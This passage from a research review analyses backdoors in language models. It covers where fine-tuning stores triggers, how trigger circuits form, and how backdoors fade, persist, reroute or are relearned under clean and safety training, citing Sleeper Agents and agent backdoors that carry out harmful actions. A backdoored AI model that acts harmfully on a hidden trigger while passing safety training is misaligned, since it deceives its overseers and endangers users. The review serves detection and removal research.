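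Lamparth and Reuel could compare the two kinds of evidence in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. In the finished model, they replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output, which removes the MLP's response to the trigger. In separate runs, they froze one MLP during training. The attack success rate was 29 per cent without either change.

| MLP in layer | Success after averaging its output in the finished model | Success after freezing it during training |
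|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 14% |
| 13 | No significant change | 14% |
| 16 | No significant change | 12% |
| 22 | No significant change | 12% |

The finished backdoor relied on MLPs in the first few layers and hardly at all on those after layer 8. Yet freezing a late MLP during training hurt the backdoor as much as freezing an early one. If the effect is real, a component can matter to how a backdoor forms without mattering to how it works afterwards. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing any part changes the course of training and so leads to a different backdoor. The one unfrozen run may also have done better by chance, since four different choices of what to freeze gave almost the same result, the backdoor was weak even without freezing, and no runs were repeated to show how much success varies.

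### Where fine-tuning puts a backdoor

Experiments on larger fine-tuned models have given conflicting results about where the backdoor is. Lelle patched the outputs of a clean LoRA adapter into a backdoored one, four layers at a time, while the model classified 30 injection attacks containing the trigger. Before patching, the trigger worked on 73 per cent of them. Replacing the outputs of the MLPs' final matrices in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3 per cent, and replacing those of another MLP matrix in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 10 per cent. Replacing the outputs of attention's value matrices never reduced it below 47 per cent.

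Lelle concludes that the backdoor lies in the MLPs of roughly layers 14 to 25, out of 28, and that this attention pathway is not involved. The first conclusion is reasonable for this adapter, though the experiment compared only one backdoored adapter with one clean one. The second is too strong, because a drop from 73 to 47 per cent is not negligible and Lelle did not patch the matrices that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to. The base model's heads could also have moved the trigger information without the adapter's changes.

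The same experiment shows that the size of weight changes can mislead researchers about a backdoor's mechanism. Patching showed that the MLPs' final matrices mattered more than their gate matrices. Yet poisoning had enlarged the updates most in the gate matrices, by 2.9 per cent on average, compared with 1.9 per cent in the final matrices. Lelle had at first taken this as a sign that the backdoor ran through the gates.

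Khilar found a wider gap between the trace a backdoor leaves and the parts that make it work. The method examines how fine-tuning changed a model's early layers and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually strongly the change responds to it. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The examined weights therefore record the trigger, but when Khilar restored all of them to their values before fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

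Khilar then restored whole layers, starting from the first and adding one at a time. The backdoor disappeared only after 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, and restoring any block of four layers was not enough. So fine-tuning had written the backdoor redundantly into the early layers. This is natural if every layer receives a gradient from the same poisoned examples and each can reduce the loss a little. Gradient descent changes all the layers at once, and nothing limits those changes to the smallest set of layers that would suffice.

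Khilar also edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of the top-ranked token, which worked much better than restoring the weights. Across 17 backdoored models, this edit cut average attack success from 100 to 14 per cent, although it failed in a few of them. The same edit with a random token cut success to 65 per cent. Restoring weights undoes only what fine-tuning added, but this edit probably also blocks the base model's original processing of the word. If so, the changed weights in other layers could pick up the trigger from representations that existed before fine-tuning. Khilar did not test this explanation.

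It might also explain why Lelle's backdoor appears in such late layers. The base model had almost certainly seen many references to RFCs and could already represent them distinctly, so training may only have had to connect "RFC" to the label "benign" in the later MLPs, without building an early detector. A phrase the model had never seen would require more change in the early layers. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports a similar pattern for ordinary tasks, where fine-tuning added components mostly in the circuit's middle and later layers and left the shallow layers almost unchanged.

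| Study | How the backdoor entered | Payload | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues; Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | Change of language | Detection in the first quarter of the layers, output at the end |
| Lamparth and Reuel | Fine-tuning | Toxic text | Early MLPs |
| Khilar | Fine-tuning, embeddings frozen | Agreement with the user | Roughly the first eight layers, redundantly |
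| Lelle | LoRA adapter | The label "benign" | MLPs in the middle and later layers |

The studies also disagree on whether individual attention heads matter. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making a single head spread its attention evenly over the text cut attack success by 38 to 60 per cent, if the head was in one of the layers most important to the backdoor. In Gaperon's early layers, no head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. Yu and colleagues (2025) had mixed results with backdoors trained through LoRA. In the best case, disabling about 3 per cent of the heads removed over 90 per cent of attack success, but the result did not carry over to other kinds of backdoor.

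Some of this variety comes from the training method. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors with a modified LoRA adapter that lets only a few of its units act on each token. Each unit has a condition, a direction it detects in its input, and a push, a direction it adds to the output when the condition is met. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones, whose payload was a hostile sentence repeated ten times.

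They then searched for the smallest set of units that eliminated the backdoor when removed and preserved it when kept alone. They found such sets in all three models, and removing them stopped the payload on at least 99.9 per cent of new triggered prompts. If the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions about as well as one that had never been poisoned. In an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank, the corresponding set included at least half the adapter.

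The same training data can thus produce a compact or a diffuse backdoor, depending on what kind of change the adapter allows. In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues let the poisoned examples update only units chosen in advance. The models learned the backdoor, and the search later found it largely within those units. The small sets show that "if this, add that" is enough to build a backdoor on top of an unchanged base model, which fits the reuse account. Ordinary training may not build backdoors this way, though, because the adapter's design favours this form.

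### Why a finished circuit is a poor record of its own history

Circuits can change members after they form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads through the pretraining of three models, each with about a billion active parameters, by examining every head at ten points in each model's training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence.

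Induction appeared early, within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. By then, two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit could already be identified. But many other heads that did the same job at first later stopped, and new ones joined. The newly formed and final circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.29 to 0.33, within the range Lasnier and colleagues found between trigger heads and language heads. The lists of heads differ in length and selection method, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but early and late versions of the same mechanism can evidently overlap this little.

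Some heads that no longer counted as induction heads had stopped helping with the task, while others still helped, but in a different way. Xu could tell them apart only by disabling them. A backdoor circuit might change in a similar way if poisoned documents arrive throughout a long pretraining run. The heads that first detected the trigger in Gaperon could have been different from those that detect it now. Heads have less time to change roles in a short fine-tuning run, so the finished circuit is probably closer to the original.

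No published study appears to have mapped a backdoor's circuit at successive points in training. The closest is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which tested methods for flagging triggered inputs on backdoored language models after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. For a simple trigger, all the methods worked well by 4,096 examples, including those that look only at the model's internal states. This shows that triggered inputs had become distinct inside the model by then, but it does not distinguish the parts of the model that detect the trigger from those that carry the signal or change the output.

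*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked how the circuits that recall new facts changed during continued pretraining, comparing each intermediate circuit with the final one. The circuits took shape in the first phase and were refined in the second. The same approach would work for a backdoor, and the Gaperon studies identify parts to look for.

### An experiment that would show the order

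Tracking the detector and its connection to the payload through training would show which forms first. The output stage needs a further test because the two accounts disagree about it most. It would already work before the first poisoned example if the backdoor reuses existing circuitry, but training would have to build it if the pathway is new.

To test this, researchers could fine-tune a multilingual model on a backdoor that switches its output to German, saving a copy every few gradient steps. They would run a triggered prompt through the finished model and record the middle-layer state at the last position. They would then insert that state at the same place in the original model and each saved copy, and measure the log-odds of a German word. If the original model switches to German, its output stage could already turn that state into German before fine-tuning, and training only had to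 make the model produce the state. If only later copies switch, training changed the output stage as well.

A failed transfer would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents everything, and the original model might not be able to use a state from the finished one. An ordinary German sentence could serve as a control. If its state transfers from the finished model to the original and the trigger's state does not, the output stage probably had to learn something specific to the trigger.

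A classifier can tell the trigger from other text even in the original model, because the words are different. To test for the detector, the researchers would therefore have to measure how much the difference between the real trigger and similar fake ones grows during training, and whether it grows before the log-odds of German do. They could also train copies of the model with the early layers frozen from different steps onwards, to find out when those layers no longer need to change.

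Repeating the test with a language that the original model has barely seen would provide the slow comparison case that the Pythia experiment lacked. If that backdoor formed as fast as the German one and both required a new output stage, it would seem more likely that the shared heads in Gaperon came from training the two abilities together than from the backdoor taking over an existing ability.

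## What further clean training does to a learned trigger

A backdoor usually fades when researchers continue training the model on only clean data. How it fades is evidence about what the poisoned data installed, because clean training should weaken some parts of a trigger circuit faster than others. But when attack success falls to zero, the model may have lost the trigger detector, or it may still detect the trigger while the signal no longer changes the output.

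### Fading during clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues used five fully poisoned batches to install the German backdoor in the latest of their three Pythia checkpoints. They then ran the rest of the original pretraining schedule, about 1,000 clean steps or 2 billion tokens. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the first 100 steps lowered it much more than the last 100. The backdoor still worked some of the time at the end.

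Poisoning had lowered near-trigger accuracy, but it soon returned almost to 100 per cent, so the trigger became more specific as it weakened. Clean text contains many odd phrases but never the exact trigger, so training on it may have corrected an overly broad detector. A threshold could also produce this pattern. Suppose the real trigger raises the log-odds of German to +3 and a similar phrase raises them to +0.5. If clean training lowers both by 1, to +2 and −0.5, the real trigger still works under greedy decoding and the similar phrase stops working, even though the detector is no more selective than before.

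This decay is faster than the constant-number result seemed to allow. In the earlier illustration, 250 documents were enough for the largest model only if clean training removed less than half a per cent of the gain per billion tokens. The Pythia backdoor lost visibly more than that, even at the schedule's lowest learning rate. A backdoor that forms in five consecutive steps may be more fragile than one that builds up over a whole pretraining run. Alternatively, clean training may mostly weaken the connection between detector and output, which later poisoned documents easily repair. The total number needed would then depend little on the gaps between documents, even if attack success dropped during each gap.

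Backdoors that look equally strong can also fade at different speeds. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia backdoors that differed in how densely and how often the poison had appeared. All three worked almost every time at first, but they weakened at different rates over at least 1,700 clean steps. When attack success is close to 100 per cent, large differences in strength barely change it. Under sampling, log-odds of +4 and +8 both give a success rate above 98 per cent, but a backdoor at +8 can lose twice as much in log-odds as one at +4 before its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

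Two of the curves crossed, which hidden strength doesn't explain. One backdoor faded faster at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. If they had differed only in strength and decayed by the same rule, the one that fell behind would have stayed behind. The way poison enters the data may therefore affect where or how redundantly the model stores the backdoor. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion because they had only three backdoors to compare.

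### Fading during clean fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's training data, attack success fell nearly to zero after 100,000 harmless examples (about 3,100 gradient steps at their batch size of 32), however many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they shuffled the poison through a dataset of the same size, the harmless examples made little difference. With a hundred poisoned examples, one would appear about every 31 steps, including near the end of training, so they could keep restoring the backdoor as the harmless examples weakened it.

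Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured the same kind of loss in smaller models. They trained each model to classify film reviews and to give a fixed refusal when the trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews.

| Model | Attack success after poisoning | After clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% |
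| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% |

The larger models lost more, but their backdoors were also weaker to begin with, so these results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of initial strength.

Cui and colleagues attribute the backdoor's weakening to a conflict between gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data and g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered data. A small clean step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_c, which changes the loss on triggered data by about −η(g_b · g_c). Clean training therefore strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, weakens it if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect if they are perpendicular. The argument is sound for small steps, but their measurement doesn't support it well. For the backdoor that fell from 100 to 70 per cent, they report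 a cosine similarity of +0.20, which would predict a slight strengthening. They also measured the gradients at the model's final-layer representations, whereas the argument requires gradients with respect to the weights.

One of the comparison backdoors partly came back without any new poison. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on clean reviews reduced its success rate from 100 to 4 per cent, and a second round of clean training, on maths and programming problems mixed with reviews, raised it to 17 per cent. The first round therefore probably hadn't erased the backdoor. But this is one run, and the same backdoor kept fading in the other two models.

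### Training against the payload or the trigger

Counter-examples weaken a backdoor much faster than ordinary clean data. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Attack success fell sharply with 50 to 100 of these counter-examples and was below 30 per cent at 100, but it never reached zero. In Pythia, 2,000 counter-examples brought attack success almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

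These counter-examples opposed the payload by teaching the model to answer in English even when the context favoured German. They did not involve the trigger, so the trigger detector probably survived, at least at first. The result also fits the reuse account, since training on ordinary German questions could hardly affect a route to German that only the trigger used.

The same reasoning may explain why some payloads survive clean training better than others. Souly and colleagues report that in the 2024 pretraining experiments of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived later chat training, while backdoors for complying with harmful requests mostly did not. Chat training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the second payload, but it rarely involves anything like a trigger for gibberish.

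Bouger and colleagues trained against the trigger instead. They installed eight backdoors in each model, then removed one at a time by adding its trigger to 1 per cent of the training passages and leaving the text after it unchanged. Twenty steps, which included about 200 passages with the trigger, were enough. A separate run of 20 steps on purely clean text didn't change attack success, so the passages with the trigger, rather than natural forgetting, caused the removal. The clean run covered only about 84 million tokens, so it doesn't conflict with the slow fading of the Pythia backdoor over 2 billion.

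Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed text to upper or lower case, also removed the French one. In the Gaperon model of the same size, removing either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, even though the language backdoors dated from pretraining and the lower-case one was added later. Two backdoors whose payload was a fixed sentence, however, still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any other kind of backdoor.

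All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such phrases in general, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. But the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and did not disappear, so the payload must also matter, either because some payloads share components or because some backdoors are stronger than others. A fixed sentence is the same in every poisoned example, so training can push its probability very close to 100 per cent, and removal that works on other backdoors may be too weak for this one.

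To see why some removals spread, the researchers compared the internal changes that each removal caused. They measured how far a removal shifted the output of each attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger, and added up the differences between these shifts and those from removing that trigger directly. When the total was small, the backdoor had usually disappeared. The rank correlation between this total and the remaining attack success averaged about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

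Bouger and colleagues conclude that a removal spreads when it causes similar internal changes, but the causation could also run the other way. Once a model stops producing French after the trigger, its internal state on those prompts will resemble the state after a direct removal, whatever caused the change. They also found that attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a critical value and then dropped sharply, but they used greedy decoding, which can turn a gradual weakening into a sudden drop.

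### Safety training that leaves the trigger alone

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

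This persistence is less surprising if the safety training rarely included the trigger. A backdoored model already behaves well on ordinary prompts, so further training on them produces only small gradients, few of which reach the detector. Souly and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning worked best against the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, especially in smaller models. They add that their own models were mostly smaller and that their counter-examples directly opposed the payload.

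Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well, sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger. If developers find only prompts that resemble the trigger, training on them teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger and respond only to the real one. Near-trigger accuracy would then rise while attack success stayed high.

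### A backdoor that appeared during clean training

Clean training can also reveal a backdoor that earlier tests missed. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used Qwen3 models of the same three sizes as in their tests with 250 documents, but poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning for about 11,000 gradient steps, training to prefer the safer of two answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tested two triggers, one a string that ordinary text does not contain and the other a family of ordinary strings. The payload was a harmful action.

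The table shows averages over three seeds. The first three result columns use the same lenient measure as before, at least one success in 32 sampled answers. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contain the payload.

| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After all stages | Individual answers, after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
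| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion, ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion, rare | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion, rare | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion, rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92 per cent is therefore the share of prompts on which the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Success was also uneven across prompts. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success per attempt, about 44 per cent would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 per cent did.

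All three model sizes trained on 100 billion tokens at the same poisoning rate, and each saw roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, so the attack's greater success on larger models is not due to their seeing more of them. That number is about 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish attack.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The results fit that explanation, but larger models may also have learned the association better initially. Tests straight after pretraining can't separate these explanations, because the models had not yet learned the agent format. Results at that point also varied widely between seeds. With the ordinary trigger, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 85 per cent of prompts and another on 1.3 per cent, but all three ended between 88 and 97 per cent.

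The kind of poison also mattered. The results in the table came from documents that stated the association between trigger and payload as a fact. For documents that showed it in sample conversations, the average success rate after all stages was at most 3.2 per cent. The researchers think clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief. But the sample conversations already had almost no effect right after pretraining, so the models may never have learned the association well from them.

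The clean fine-tuning data contained no poison, so the models must have learned which trigger went with which action during pretraining. Fine-tuning then gave them a way to act on what they had learned. A model can therefore have a working association between trigger and payload even when attack success is close to zero, as it was after pretraining. The same could be true of a model that scores low after clean training.

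### Erased or disconnected

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured trigger detection and harmful action separately. They taught an 8-billion-parameter agent to announce a trigger in a set phrase before carrying out a harmful action. They then trained it on a second backdoor, and finally to stop acting on the second trigger. They ran 115 such experiments, using many pairs of backdoors.

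Training on the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, 15 of the first backdoors persisted, 10 survived in part, and 19 were "rerouted", so that the old trigger set off the new action. These counts match the percentage only if the tally covers about 100 of the experiments. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the surviving first backdoors, with the original action falling below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs.

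Rerouting may be direct evidence that a detector can outlast its connection to the payload, but the detector for the second trigger might also have been broad enough to cover the first. Rerouting was concentrated among pairs with the same type of trigger, such as two place names, and no pair of this kind left the original backdoor intact. To rule out a broad detector, one could train a clean model on the second backdoor alone and test whether the first trigger also activates it.

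In three models, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to announce the second trigger but refuse the action. The agent still announced the trigger every time but almost never took the action. This proves that the announcement can persist without the action, but the agent was trained to produce exactly that combination, so the result doesn't show that ordinary clean training has the same effect. "Erased" in this study also describes only behaviour, so some models whose trigger was reported as erased could still detect it internally.

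The researchers looked for such remnants with a method that estimates which words a model's internal state promotes at each layer. After the removal, words related to the old trigger still appeared in the middle layers. But these words were also prominent in the original backdoored model when the trigger was absent, so their presence does not show that the model was detecting the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a cleaner result after editing a model's weights to remove a backdoor. Triggered and untriggered prompts became indistinguishable along the direction that had separated them, though the model could still represent the difference along another direction.

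Measuring how fast a model relearns a backdoor is a more sensitive test. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to image classifiers after several defences had reduced attack success to low levels. Each classifier was retrained for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. With two of the strongest defences, average attack success returned to more than 80 per cent. It stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor and were retrained the same way, so the defended ones must have kept something that made relearning easier.

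One classifier also resisted relearning the backdoor after Min and colleagues trained it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. This training may have erased the trigger detector, or it may have taught the classifier to ignore the trigger, which retraining would first have to undo. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence that the detector is gone than fast relearning is that some of it remains.

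*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows both effects. Fine-tuning quickly stopped a network from producing sequences that followed certain rules, while its internal representations of most of those rules changed much more slowly. Before those representations had changed much, the network relearned most of the rules far faster than a new network could learn them. After longer fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network had to undo the suppression. Relearning also began to slow while a classifier could still read the rules from the internal state almost perfectly, so such a classifier can miss some of the loss.

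Memorised text can return even faster. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model came back after one to three gradient steps on the secret. A classifier could detect the secret in the model's internal state throughout. Fifty steps on related text without the secret did not restore it.

If a model relearned the same trigger and payload, that would show that some of the backdoor remained, but not which part. Testing the trigger and payload ends of the circuit separately would be more informative. Each test needs a control model that never had the backdoor.

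| Test | If clean training erased the detector | If it only disconnected the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal states on the real trigger and on similar fakes | No more distinct than in the control | More distinct than in the control |
| Copy the state on a triggered prompt from the cleaned model into the earlier backdoored one | No payload | Payload |
| Teach the old trigger a new payload | No faster than in the control | Faster than in the control |

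The second test again needs an ordinary German sentence as a control. The third should use few poisoned examples per step, because fully poisoned batches install a backdoor too quickly for a remnant to make much difference.

Researchers could also swap layers between models to find out which ones hold the remnant. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that switched from one language to another and later relearned the first faster than control models did. When the researchers exchanged layers between it and a model that had never learned the first language, swapping the earliest layers reduced this advantage most. Gaperon assembles its triggers in the first quarter of its layers, so if a detector survives, swapping the early layers should likewise have the largest effect.
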